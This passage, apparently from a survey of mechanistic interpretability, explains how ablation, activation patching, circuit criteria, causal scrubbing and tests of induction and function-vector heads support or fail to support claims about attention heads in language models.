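*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports the opposite result in a transformer whose second layer contains several induction heads. Keeping only Head 3 in that layer gave an accuracy of about 98%, and so did ablating only Head 3. Head 3 was therefore sufficient among the heads of its layer but not necessary, because the weaker heads could together do the task without it. The first layer was intact in both cases, so the result does not show that Head 3 could do the task without the rest of the model.

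These heads could be contributing separately even though they look redundant when measured by accuracy. Suppose Head 3 adds 6 to the logit difference, the others together add 5, and the model answers correctly whenever the total is above 3. Either contribution is enough for a correct answer, so the accuracy results look like those for $4 \times \max(a, b)$. But removing Head 3 lowers the logit difference by the full 6, from 11 to 5, so the other heads do not replace its contribution. This is close to the study's own explanation that the heads' effects add up.

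### What the corrupted prompt changes

*Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) lists what the result of a restoration test depends on besides the head: the source of the copied activation, the run that receives it, the place in the model, the tokens covered and the measure of behaviour. It also uses a single-prompt variant, in which the researcher ablates a head and then restores its normal output at only some tokens. Restoring it only while the model reads the prompt, or only while it writes the answer, helps show when the model needs the head.

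With two prompts, patching misses any head whose output is the same for both, even if the model needs that head.

Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways to corrupt the prompts about names. The table adapts some of them to the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and shows only the names.

| Names in the corrupted prompt | Expected answer | What differs from "Mary and John … John" |
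|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … Mary | John | The right name and its position |
| John and Mary … Mary | John | The right name, but not its position |
| Mary and John … Alice | No single right name | Whether a name is repeated |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | No single right name | All the names, and whether one is repeated |

A head might signal only that the repeated name was the second of the two. It would write the same output for "Mary and John … John" and "John and Mary … Mary", so copying its output between those prompts would have no effect. It would write a different output for "Mary and John … Mary", so a restoration test using that prompt could detect the head.

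Small differences between prompts make removal less sensitive but restoration more sensitive, because a single head is more likely to supply everything that is missing. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend small differences when looking for relevant heads and a wider range of differences when checking a proposed explanation.

Zhang and Nanda measured how much these choices matter in GPT-2 small. They restored each head in turn over 500 prompts and counted it as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. When they corrupted only the second occurrence of the repeated name, they failed to detect most of the three main heads that copy the right name to the output. When they corrupted the first two names instead, they detected all three in almost every version of the test. A researcher who tried only the first kind of corruption might have concluded that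 these heads were unimportant.

They also compared the effects of replacing a name and of adding random noise to its embedding. The main name-copying heads normally put an average attention weight of 0.58 on the correct name. After a replacement, the heads attended in the same way but with the two names' roles exchanged. After noise was added, they divided their attention almost evenly, with 0.26 on the correct name and 0.21 on the other.

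Besides removing information, the noise seems to have disrupted how these heads work. Restoring the heads that steer them towards the right name recovered 104% of the logit difference when words had been replaced, but only 49% when noise had been added. Noise also made a first-layer head that helps detect the repeated name look harmful. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend replacing words with similar ones where possible, which keeps both prompts close to the model's usual input.

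### What the measure changes

The logit difference can make damage look like recovery. Suppose it is 3.5 on the clean prompt and −3.5 on the corrupted one. If a copied output disrupts the model so that it gives "Mary" and "John" equal logits, the logit difference rises to 0. This counts as a recovery of 3.5 / 7.0, or 50%, although the model still does not favour "Mary" over "John".

Heimersheim and Nanda warn of this and advise checking each answer's logit or log-probability separately. In this example, such damage could not produce a recovery of 1.0, like the Gemma head's, because damage alone doesn't make the model rank the original answer above the other. It could in principle contribute to smaller scores, such as 0.32, the highest single-head recovery in Ministral.

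Probability has a different weakness, since it cannot fall below zero. GPT-2 small has two heads that work against the right name, and Zhang and Nanda's replacement test detected both with the logit difference but only one with probability. In the corrupted run, the probability of the original answer averaged 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower that average by at most 0.03. A head counted as detected only if it lowered the average by more than 0.027, and the missed head lowered it by 0.022. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability started at only 0.0005, and the test detected neither head with probability.

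A ratio of probabilities, which Vig and colleagues used, can exaggerate how much components depend on each other, because it grows exponentially with the logit difference. If two components each add 2.3 to the logit difference, each one alone multiplies the ratio by about 10, an effect of 10 − 1 = 9. Together they multiply it by about 100, an effect of 99. This is far more than the sum of their separate effects, 18, even though their contributions to the logit difference are additive.

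Vig and colleagues found that the indirect effects of individual neurons in GPT-2 small added up to only 4.0, while changing all neurons together had an effect of 112.3. They concluded that neurons amplify each other's effects. For heads, the sum of the separate effects differed from the joint effect by at most 11.3% in any of their GPT-2 models. This contrast may partly arise because effects in the pronoun test were much smaller, averaging about 0.25 in GPT-2 small, and effects measured as ratios are almost additive when they are small. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that heads work more independently than neurons.

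### Whether an effect carries over

By patching heads one at a time, a researcher may find that one head changes the logit difference by 0.5. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) explains why this generally does not justify using that figure to predict what happens when another head changes too.

Suppose an earlier head $A$ feeds a later head $B$, and represent their outputs by single numbers, $a$ and $b$. When a researcher patches $A$, $B$ recomputes its output, for example as $b = ma + c$. When the researcher patches $B$, $A$ keeps its clean value $a_0$. Now add this term to any formula that fits the results:

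$$\lambda\,(a - a_0)(b - ma - c)$$

The first bracket is zero whenever $A$ is clean, and the second is zero whenever $B$ has recomputed its output from $A$. The new formula therefore fits all the single-head results as well as the old one for any $\lambda$, but its predictions can be very different when both heads change.

The problem grows with the number of heads. A general cubic formula for two heads has 10 coefficients, and single-head patching can determine only 7 independent combinations of them, leaving 30% of the possibilities untested. With five heads, a cubic formula has 56 coefficients and patching determines 16 combinations, leaving 71.4% untested. These figures assume that each head's output depends linearly on the earlier ones. In the real models Kadu and colleagues examined, single-head patching provided some evidence about every cubic formula they considered, but often very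 little about interactions.

Their solution is to measure $B$'s effect twice, once with $A$ clean and once with $A$ changed. If $m$ is the logit difference and a prime marks a changed output, the test calculates

$$\big[m(A', B') - m(A', B)\big] - \big[m(A, B') - m(A, B)\big]$$

The second bracket is the ordinary effect of patching $B$. The first bracket needs two extra runs, both with $A$ changed, in which the researcher sets $B$'s output instead of letting the model recompute it. If the result is close to zero, patching $B$ has about the same effect when $A$ is changed.

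Kadu and colleagues tried this in GPT-2 small with a head that steers later heads away from the repeated name and one of the heads that copy the right name. Changing the steering head altered the effect of the copying head's output by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. They then set criteria in advance and repeated the test on 24 new prompts. All eight sentence templates met the criteria.

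The evidence concerns one pair of heads, and Kadu and colleagues call it exploratory because their comparison with control heads was inconclusive. It suggests that the steering head influences the answer through this copying head mainly by changing the copying head's output, and hardly at all by changing how the rest of the model responds to that output.

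## Sets of heads: circuit faithfulness, completeness and minimality

In GPT-2 small, the heads that copy "Mary" to the output depend on earlier heads to direct them away from "John", and other heads can partly replace them. An explanation that named only one copying head would leave out both the earlier heads and the replacements. Researchers therefore usually propose a circuit, a set of components that together account for one behaviour, and test the whole set.

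A useful circuit has to reproduce the model's behaviour (faithfulness), include everything that contributes to it (completeness), and leave out everything that doesn't (minimality). Faithfulness alone is not enough, because the whole model reproduces the behaviour perfectly and explains nothing. Wang and colleagues turned these requirements into formulas in 2022 and applied them to their account of how GPT-2 small chooses "Mary".

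### The indirect-object circuit

In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the missing name is the indirect object, the person who receives the drink. Wang and colleagues built such sentences from 15 templates and 100 first names. They proposed that the model finds the names in the sentence, discards the one that occurs twice and outputs the one that remains.

"Interpretability in the Wild" searched for the responsible heads by working backwards from the output. Its method, path patching, replaces a head's output with that head's output on a sentence with three different names, but lets only selected later components receive the replacement. This measures how a head affects, for example, the queries of one later head, without the effects that pass through other heads. The search identified 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven classes.

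| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Mark the word after the first "John" as following "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction heads | 4 | Signal the same repetition, using the mark left by the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
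| Name movers | 3 | Copy the name they attend to, usually "Mary", to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Take over some of the copying when the name movers are missing |

The S-inhibition heads pass on two signals: which name occurred twice and where it first occurred. Both affect the name movers, but the position signal has the larger effect.

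The researchers found the backup heads when they removed all three name movers and the logit difference fell by only 5%, an example of self-repair. They listed the eight heads outside the other classes that had the largest direct effects after the removal. Only four of the eight behaved much like ordinary name movers. One of the others attended mainly to the first "John" and copied it.

### Three criteria

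Let $F(X)$ be the average logit difference when the heads in $X$ are intact and an average replaces the output of every other head. Wang and colleagues took these averages from sentences with three different names, separately for each template and position. Averages from the original sentences would have kept the information that one name occurs twice. If $M$ is the set of all heads, $C$ is the circuit and $\setminus$ means "without", the criteria are:

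$$\text{faithfulness:}\quad |F(M) - F(C)| \text{ is small}$$

$$\text{completeness:}\quad |F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)| \text{ is small for every } K \subseteq C$$

$$\text{minimality:}\quad \text{for every } v \in C, \text{ some } K \subseteq C \setminus \{v\} \text{ makes } |F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)| \text{ large}$$

A circuit is faithful if it performs like the full model on its own. It is complete if the two still perform alike after removing any set of the circuit's heads from both. It is minimal if each of its heads affects performance once some of the circuit's other heads are removed.

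To see what each criterion adds, suppose a model has four heads and its score is $4 \times \min(a, \max(b, c))$. The model needs head $a$ and at least one of $b$ and $c$, while head $d$ has no effect.

| Proposed circuit | Faithful | Complete | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a, b$ | Yes | No: without $b$, the circuit scores 0 and the model 4 | Yes |
| $a, b, c$ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| $a, b, c, d$ | Yes | Yes | No: removing $d$ never changes the score |

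Ablating heads one at a time in the intact model cannot distinguish $c$ from $d$, because neither ablation changes the score. The minimality criterion distinguishes them because removing $c$ after $b$ lowers the score from 4 to 0, while removing $d$ never changes the score, whichever other heads have already been removed.

### How the circuit scored

With the 26 heads as the only working attention heads, the logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, or 87% of the model's performance. Wang and colleagues also left all the feed-forward parts intact, and the model could not do the task without those parts.

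For comparison, they tested a simpler circuit that left out the backup heads, the negative name movers and three of the less clear-cut heads that detect repetition. With half as many heads, it came within 0.1 of the model. Judged on faithfulness alone, the simpler circuit would be the better explanation. Its close match may partly be luck, because leaving out the negative name movers raises the score, which can offset the loss from leaving out the other heads.

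The two circuits differed in completeness. When the researchers removed random circuit heads or a whole class of heads, the 26-head circuit performed similarly to the model, but the simpler circuit, which had no backup heads, performed much worse.

A circuit with 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test them all. Wang and colleagues also searched for bad cases by adding heads to $K$ one at a time to widen the gap between circuit and model. The worst gap they found was 3.09, nearly as large as the intact model's logit difference. One set from this search combined two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. The simpler circuit had similarly large worst gaps. The 26-head circuit is therefore not complete by the paper's own definition, and the researchers say it fails the hardest tests.

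The minimality results show how backup heads meet the criterion. In these runs, the circuit scored 2.62 with no heads removed and 2.11 without the name movers. Removing six of the backup heads one after another then lowered the score to 1.88, 1.65, 1.49, 1.37, 0.95 and 0.81. Each of the 26 heads changed the score by at least 1% of the model's original logit difference for some choice of $K$, though the change was only 0.04 for the two weakest backups.

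That standard is lenient because the researchers could choose a different $K$ for each head, and a head outside the circuit might also reach 1% for some $K$. The formula also ignores the direction of the effect. One name mover qualified because removing it after the other two *raised* the score from 1.91 to 2.11, although it is supposed to help.

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) replaces such judgements with statistical tests. A published circuit for completing Python documentation passed the test of minimality. But removing 20% of the connections from two of the circuits examined hardly changed how well they approximated the model.

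Wang and colleagues also used their account to design inputs that would make the model fail. If the model relies on finding the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time. It did so only 0.4% of the time when the extra mention was of "John" instead. The researchers concede that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit.

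### A simpler test of completeness

Many later studies, including *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use "completeness" for the share of the behaviour remaining after ablating the whole circuit, which is one minus the circuit's necessity. This is the special case of Wang and colleagues' criterion where $K$ is the whole circuit, so that the gap is $|F(\varnothing) - F(M \setminus C)|$, where $\varnothing$ means that no head is left intact.

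This version needs one ablation instead of 67 million, but it can miss backup heads. In the four-head model, the circuit $a, b$ scores 4 alone, and ablating it leaves 0, since $c$ contributes nothing without $a$. The circuit therefore scores perfectly on faithfulness and completeness even though it omits $c$, which ablating only $b$ would have revealed.

The backup name movers in GPT-2 small probably resemble $c$, because they too depend on other heads for information about which name to avoid. The paper's near-perfect scores for about 200 neurons that make verbs agree with their subjects in Llama 3.1 8B are good evidence that the rest of the model cannot do the task without them, but they do not rule out that other neurons could replace some of the 200.

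### Causal scrubbing

The three criteria test which heads belong to a circuit, so the scores would be the same even if the researchers had described every head's role wrongly. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, describes a method that also tests the roles. If a hypothesis implies that two inputs are equivalent for some component, swapping the component's activations between those inputs should not change the behaviour.

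Suppose a model receives three numbers and must output whether either of the first two is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that component $A$ checks the first number, $B$ checks the second, $D$ combines the two results and $C$ is irrelevant. On the input (5, 6, 7), a researcher may then replace the activation of $A$ with its activation on (8, 0, 4), because the first number is greater than 3 in both. The researcher may not do the same for $B$, because 6 is greater than 3 and 0 is not. The activation of $C$ may come from any input.

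The full procedure makes all such swaps at once:

1. Choose a random reference input and start from the model's output.
2. For each component that should matter there, choose a random input on which, according to the hypothesis, it would represent the same thing.
3. Give the components that should not matter their activations on an unrelated random input.
4. Treat the inputs of each important component in the same way, and continue back to the start of the model.
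5. Run the model with these activations, average the result over many reference inputs and compare it with the intact model's.

The hypothesis that the S-inhibition heads signal only the position of the repeated name would allow swaps between any two sentences that repeat the second name. Such a swap would also change the heads' signal for which name is repeated. Wang and colleagues found that this signal matters too, so performance should drop somewhat.

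Redwood Research tested the method on a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance. It scored each hypothesis on a scale where 100% is the intact model's loss and 0% is the loss with shuffled labels. A hypothesis about which three heads inform the output, and how one of them works, scored 84%. Adding a detailed account of the other two heads lowered the score to 72%. More specific hypotheses usually score lower because they permit more swaps. In tests of the most detailed one, a single run combined activations from up to 51 inputs.

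The method also showed that a standard account of induction heads was incomplete. In a two-layer model, the simple version of that account recovered only 35% of performance. A version that let the heads match three consecutive tokens instead of one, and added several other routes for information, recovered 86%.

A high causal scrubbing score can still be misleading. If two features always occur together in the data, the method cannot show which one a component detects. A hypothesis can also score too high if it leaves out heads that suppress the behaviour, such as the negative name movers. The method is also awkward to apply to components that represent a quantity, because it allows swaps only between inputs that agree exactly.

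Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop causal scrubbing, later wrote that the method's main contribution was negative results, which led the team to give up interpretability research. He doubted that anyone had produced a very faithful explanation of a model larger than a toy, and suggested judging methods by their performance on practical tasks. Another participant replied that causal scrubbing had worked reasonably well on several tiny models.

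### Sparse models that pass one test and fail another

A language model trained to have simple circuits should be the most likely to satisfy causal scrubbing. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models at OpenAI on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero, so that each component could connect to only a few others. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

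They gave the models 20 tasks with two possible next tokens, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of components that kept the loss at a chosen level. The components were much smaller than heads, for example single neurons or entries in a head's query vector. The circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. One circuit for closing strings had 12 components and 9 connections.

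Under mean ablation, these circuits were sufficient, because the circuit alone reached the target loss, and necessary, because ablating only the circuit severely damaged performance. The researchers improved the sufficiency result slightly by rescaling and shifting the circuit's final logits after removing everything else. They say it is unclear whether that step is justified in general.

The circuits did not meet the standard of causal scrubbing, for two reasons. First, activations that supposedly had the same meaning were not always interchangeable. When Gao and colleagues restricted every component in a circuit to two values, "on" and "off", the circuits still worked for some tasks but not for others. One component had three meaningful levels, for text outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list. Second, causal scrubbing requires that the components outside the circuit can be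 replaced with their activations on any other text, which was much harder to achieve in early experiments than replacing them with their averages.

A circuit can pass with mean ablation and fail with resampling, as an invented example shows. Suppose a circuit contributes $1 + u$ to the logit difference, where $u$ is noise that is equally likely to be 0.8 or −0.8, and a component outside the circuit contributes $-u$. The noise cancels, so the intact model's logit difference is always 1. Replacing the outside component's output with its average, 0, makes the logit difference 0.2 or 1.8, and the answer is still right. If its output on a random other text is used instead, the noise no longer reliably cancels. In a quarter of cases the logit difference is 1 − 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.6, and the answer is wrong. The outside component helps keep the model's answers steady, but mean ablation doesn't reveal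 this.

Gao and colleagues defend mean ablation by arguing that unusual activations should harm performance much more often than help it, so the method is unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is. They also point out that patching between paired prompts can miss part of a circuit. In one task, both prompts in a pair used the same variable name, so patching would have ignored the part that copies the name. These are good reasons to prefer mean ablation to that kind of patching, but they don't address the case above, where the average removes noise that would reach the circuit in the running model. Gao and colleagues accept that full confidence will require some form of causal scrubbing.

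### Scores that depend on the method

A circuit's score depends on more than the choice between resampling and averaging. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same combination of methods. They then re-evaluated the indirect-object circuit, measuring its logit difference as a percentage of the model's.

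Several changes moved the score away from the original 87%:

- Ablating connections between components, so that only some later components receive the replacement, gave much higher scores than ablating whole heads.
- Replacing outputs with those from another sentence gave lower scores than replacing them with averages, though the difference was statistically clear only for whole heads.
- Ablating heads outside the circuit at every position, and circuit heads at none, gave lower scores than also ablating circuit heads at positions where they have no proposed role.
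- Calculating the averages from more sentences gave higher scores.

The version that best matches Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, with specific connections at specific positions, had a median well above 100%, so the omitted parts were, on balance, weakening the behaviour.

The score also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after the division. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1.5. Dividing the averages gives 2.25 / 2.5, or 90%. Averaging the two percentages, 75% and 150%, gives 112.5%. If the model's logit difference on a prompt is close to zero, that prompt's percentage can be enormous, which may explain why Miller and colleagues found individual scores of tens of thousands of percent. Even without such outliers, the circuit matched the model on average but differed greatly from it on many prompts.

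They argue that part of this variation is unavoidable because the ablation helps define the task. They show this with a tiny transformer, compiled from a known program, that computes the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One connection carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every text. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the connection belongs to the circuit, whereas resampling preserves it, so the connection can be left out. An earlier study had judged three automatic search methods against the zero-ablation circuit, although the methods used resampling, and none recovered it fully. When each method was adapted to search for connections and judged against the resampling circuit, all three recovered it perfectly.

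A researcher can partly meet this objection by stating, before choosing the ablation, whether the circuit should explain why GPT-2 small outputs a name at all or only why it chooses one name over another. But this doesn't settle how many sentences to average over or in what order to do the arithmetic, because those choices don't correspond to different questions about the model. If a circuit's score depends heavily on them, we can learn little about the circuit from a single percentage.

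### More than one circuit

Even with a fixed method, several circuits may pass the same test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks to compute simple logical functions, such as combinations of AND and OR. The networks were so small that they could enumerate every candidate explanation. In every setting, they found that multiple circuits could reproduce the network's behaviour and that one circuit could have multiple interpretations. Several algorithms also matched the same network under intervention.

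The four-head model shows one way this can happen. The circuits $\{a, b\}$ and $\{a, c\}$ both reproduce the model's score and pass the simpler test of completeness, but only $\{a, b, c\}$ passes all three of Wang and colleagues' criteria. Some of the disagreement between circuits therefore comes from testing only for faithfulness. Méloux and colleagues point to a framework that requires an explanation to pass several complementary tests.

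That reply is limited because researchers cannot check completeness exhaustively for circuits of realistic size, and completeness does not settle which of several interpretations of the same circuit is right. The opposing argument is also limited, because the networks had no attention heads and computed functions with very few inputs. Larger models process far more varied inputs, which gives researchers more chances to tell two explanations apart, but these models also have far more possible circuits.

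Another approach is to build redundancy into the definition of a circuit. Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty (2025), in *K-MSHC*, look for the smallest set of heads from which any $K$ members can restore a model's performance to a chosen threshold while the rest of the model stays intact. Any set of $K$ heads would meet this condition, because restoring all of them restores the whole model, so the definition also requires the model to do poorly without the set.

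In Google's Gemma-9B, Chowdhary and colleagues used $K = 10$ and a threshold only a quarter of the way from the ablated model's performance to the intact model's. The model relied mostly on heads in early layers to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, and on heads in both early and late layers to solve arithmetic word problems. These sets are "sufficient" in a weaker sense than a circuit that works alone. Chowdhary and colleagues also measured how well a separate classifier could tell right from wrong examples using the model's last-layer vectors, so the heads may supply information that the model does not use in its answers.

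### Populations of heads instead of a minimal set

In larger models, a behaviour may depend on so many heads that a short list would be misleading. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) examines how models learn a labelling rule from examples in a prompt. A prompt might label six complaints "bar" and six compliments "foo", then give a new sentence for the model to label. The study covers three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, and its most detailed results are for Qwen3-4B, which has 1,152 heads.

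According to Gao and Gao, about 20 writer heads in the middle layers copy the type of each example sentence to the label after it. At the end of the prompt, about 90 reader heads attend to and collect the labels whose sentences match the new one. Later heads and feed-forward layers turn the result into an answer. Other heads make the readers more active when they detect that a label has occurred twice, and about two dozen "brake" heads suppress the most recent label.

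Some direct evidence supports the connections between these groups. When the researchers changed the examples so that the right answer flipped, patching only the outputs of 20 readers reproduced 60% of the resulting change in the model's preference. About a quarter to a third of the readers' contribution went through attention heads in the last six layers, around 40% went through the feed-forward parts of those layers, and the rest reached the logits directly.

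To test faithfulness, Gao and Gao kept 67 named heads and the late feed-forward layers, and replaced the outputs of all the other heads. They replaced these outputs only at the final position, so the model still processed the examples normally. The test therefore covers how the model reads the stored labels but not how it stores them. They measured the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one, in nats. A difference of 1 nat means the right label is about 2.7 times as likely as the wrong one.

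The results again depended heavily on the replacement value. With averages from ordinary text, the 67 heads did no better than a random set or no heads. The test could distinguish between sets only when the replacements came from prompts that used the same two labels. An early version of the control mixed up the labels, which changed some results by as much as a nat.

The results below are with resampled outputs, after a search added 12 more heads. The sufficiency scores use the earlier normalised formula for sets of heads.

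| Heads kept at the final position | Preference, labels like "foo" | Preference, labels like "zorp" | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.55 | 1.14 | 1 and 1 |
| The 79 chosen heads | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.59 and 0.51 |
| Random heads from the same layers | −0.10 | 0.16 | 0.06 and −0.03 |
| None | −0.14 | 0.19 | 0 and 0 |

The chosen heads matter, but they account for only a little over half of the behaviour. Experiments with meaningful labels, such as "animal" and "food", led the researchers to add 110 heads. With all 189, the circuit outperformed the intact model by 0.89 nats on labels like "foo" and by 1.26 nats on labels like "zorp". Gao and Gao conclude that the circuit is complete within the layers where the mechanism operates.

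Wang and colleagues' criteria test a different claim. Their faithfulness criterion requires the circuit to match the model, and a gap of 0.89 nats is larger than the intact model's entire preference of 0.55. The 79-head circuit came closer, with a gap of 0.28. The larger set seems to include most of the heads that help, but it leaves out many that suppress the answer, which also contribute to the model's behaviour.

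No single head was very important in the intact model. Removing any one head from Qwen caused a loss of at most 0.14 nats, or at most 0.09 for reader heads. Yet removing 20 readers together caused a loss of 0.74 nats, while removing 20 random heads from the same layers changed almost nothing. Removing 24 brake heads raised the preference for the right label by 1.39 nats, compared with 0.22 for random heads. The researchers chose both groups on one set of prompts and tested them on another.

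Gao and Gao explain the large numbers of heads by how little each one can contribute directly to the answer. No head in Qwen contributed more than 0.2 nats directly, so a preference of 1.3 nats needs contributions from at least seven heads. They therefore describe populations of heads and test the direction that each population reads or writes, instead of offering a minimal set. The limit on direct contributions does not by itself rule out a single essential head, because an early head could control many later heads without writing to the answer itself.

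Small outputs are only part of the reason the model needs many readers. Researchers removed 17 of the 20 and multiplied the outputs of the other three by four. This recovered only part of the loss on labels like "zorp", which fell from 0.89 to 0.46 nats, and multiplying by eight made things worse. The missing heads seem to supply information that the three strong readers lack.

These results rule out a short list of individually necessary heads, but a circuit can be minimal in Wang and colleagues' sense even if no head is individually necessary. Their criterion requires only that each head matter once some others have been removed. Gao and Gao did not test this, so some of the 189 heads may contribute nothing.

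## From causal effect to role: what else an explanation must show

An ablation can show that a model needs a head without showing what the head does. If removing a head stops a model from continuing a repeated phrase, the head may copy the next word, pass that word's position to a later head, or supply something the model needs for any text. The claim "this head copies the repeated word" implies that the head reads from the word's earlier occurrence, that its output raises the score of that word, that the model's answer depends on this output, and that the same happens with other words in other texts.

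*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) lists three conditions for saying that part of a system represents something. The part must carry information about that thing, the system must use the information for its task, and it must be possible for the part to misrepresent the thing. The third condition suggests a test for attention heads. If a head represents the next word, then in some texts it should represent the wrong word, and the model should then predict that wrong word.

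Researchers use several tests as evidence for a head's role, and each supports a different conclusion.

| Test | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate the head | The behaviour depends on the head, given the rest of the model | What the head contributes |
| Predict the word from the head's output | The output contains information about the word | Whether the model uses that information |
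| Ablate the head, then restore its own output at some tokens | The model needs the output at those tokens | What the output contains |
| Swap the output between two prompts and predict the new answer | The output carries the proposed information on prompts like these | Whether it does so on other kinds of prompt |
| Move the output to a prompt that asks for a different operation, and compare with matched controls | The output carries the operation itself | Whether other components carry it too |

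### Induction heads

Induction heads are the best-known heads with a named role. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* defines them by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. An induction head must attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching), and its output must raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying). In "lamp seven of green lamp", the head should attend from the second "lamp" to "seven" and make "seven" more likely. The tokens are random so that the model can't rely on which words usually go together.

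This definition covers what the head reads and writes, but not how much the model depends on it. The Anthropic researchers wanted to know whether induction heads produce most in-context learning, which is a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. They measured this ability by how much lower the loss was on the 500th token than on the 50th.

In models with more than one layer, the difference rose abruptly early in training, from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, and induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models showed neither change, because an induction head needs an earlier layer to identify what came before each token. When the researchers changed the architecture so that a single layer could do this, one-layer models improved as well. The timing is only indirect evidence, because models may have learned at that point to combine layers in general, which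 would make induction heads and other mechanisms possible at the same time.

Ablation provided the strongest evidence. In small models with only attention layers, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads. The researchers considered their ablations only suggestive for small models that also have feed-forward layers, since in-context learning could arise there from interactions between the two kinds of layer. Ablating one head could also understate its importance if other heads do similar work. The researchers had no ablations for their full-scale models, so the claim that induction heads produce most in-context learning in large models rested on correlations and on analogy with small ones.

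The proposed role predicts a particular mistake. In the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, "Dursley" follows "Mrs" twice before the text first mentions "Mrs Potter". After induction heads formed, the model got worse at predicting that first "Potter" because it predicted "Dursley" again. This is the kind of error the third condition requires, but the researchers observed it in the whole model and did not trace it to one head.

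A head can also meet the definition of an induction head and do other things. In a model with 13 billion parameters, one induction head processed text that gave the same sentence in English, French and German, and it attended to the word whose translation should come next. Its prefix-matching score was 0.85, but its copying score was 0.20, compared with 0.89 for a head that mainly copied literally. The researchers guessed that later layers process its output further. Another induction head was tested on lines such as "April frog: 0" and "blue pear: 3", where the categories of the two words determine the number. It placed about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right type. "Induction head" therefore describes a behaviour on random text, and the same head may have a broader role on ordinary text.

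### Function-vector heads

In-context learning can also mean doing a new task after seeing a few examples of it in the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, another candidate explanation for this ability. The outputs of function-vector heads encode the task the examples demonstrate, such as giving the opposite of each word. Adding these outputs to another run can make the model do the task without useful examples in the prompt.

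They scored every head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The induction score is the average attention weight from each token in the second copy of a random sequence to the token that followed its first occurrence. The function-vector score uses prompts with ten examples whose answers the researchers had shuffled:

$$S_{FV} = f(\tilde{p} \mid a := \bar{a})[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y]$$

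Here $\tilde{p}$ is the shuffled prompt, $\bar{a}$ is the head's average output on prompts with correct examples of the same task, and $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the model's output for the right answer $y$. The score is how much $f(\cdot)[y]$ increases when $\bar{a}$ replaces the head's own output on $\tilde{p}$.

The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score were mostly different. The two groups had no overlap in seven models and 5–15% overlap in the others. But the scores were related, since the top function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa. Ablating one group could therefore remove some of what the other group does.

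Yin and Steinhardt controlled for this by excluding the overlapping heads from each ablation. When they ablated induction heads, they spared the top 2% of function-vector heads, and vice versa. They ablated between 1% and 20% of heads by replacing their outputs with averages, and compared the results with random ablations. They tested the models on 19 tasks that had not been used to score the heads.

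Without the control, removing induction heads lowered accuracy more than removing random heads, but less than removing function-vector heads. With the control, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters lowered accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still lowered it considerably. The gap between the two types grew with model size, and in the smallest model removing either type had about the same effect.

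Yin and Steinhardt got different results when they measured in-context learning as the Anthropic researchers had, by comparing the loss on early and late tokens. By this measure, removing induction heads had the larger effect in models with at least 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed in bigger models. Much of the apparent conflict between the studies therefore comes from using "in-context learning" to mean two different abilities.

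The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads. Their score already measures whether a head's output helps the model answer prompts that contain examples, while the induction score measures only attention on random text. It doesn't test whether the head copies what it attends to, which the original definition required. Running the ablations on new tasks shows that the result extends beyond the tasks used for scoring, but the two groups were still chosen by different kinds of measure. The control also excludes heads that score highly on both measures, so it can't show whether those heads' induction behaviour contributes to the task.

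Induction can still be essential when the task is to continue a pattern, as in Crosbie and Shutova's experiment with repeating letters. But Yin and Steinhardt's results make it unlikely that induction explains how models perform most tasks they learn from examples.

The two types may also be related through training. In the Pythia models, which have public checkpoints from throughout training, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads started with high induction scores that later fell, but no head changed in the other direction. A head's role can therefore change during training. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction is a simpler mechanism that helps the model learn the function-vector mechanism, but they didn't test this by removing induction heads during training.

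### The interchange test

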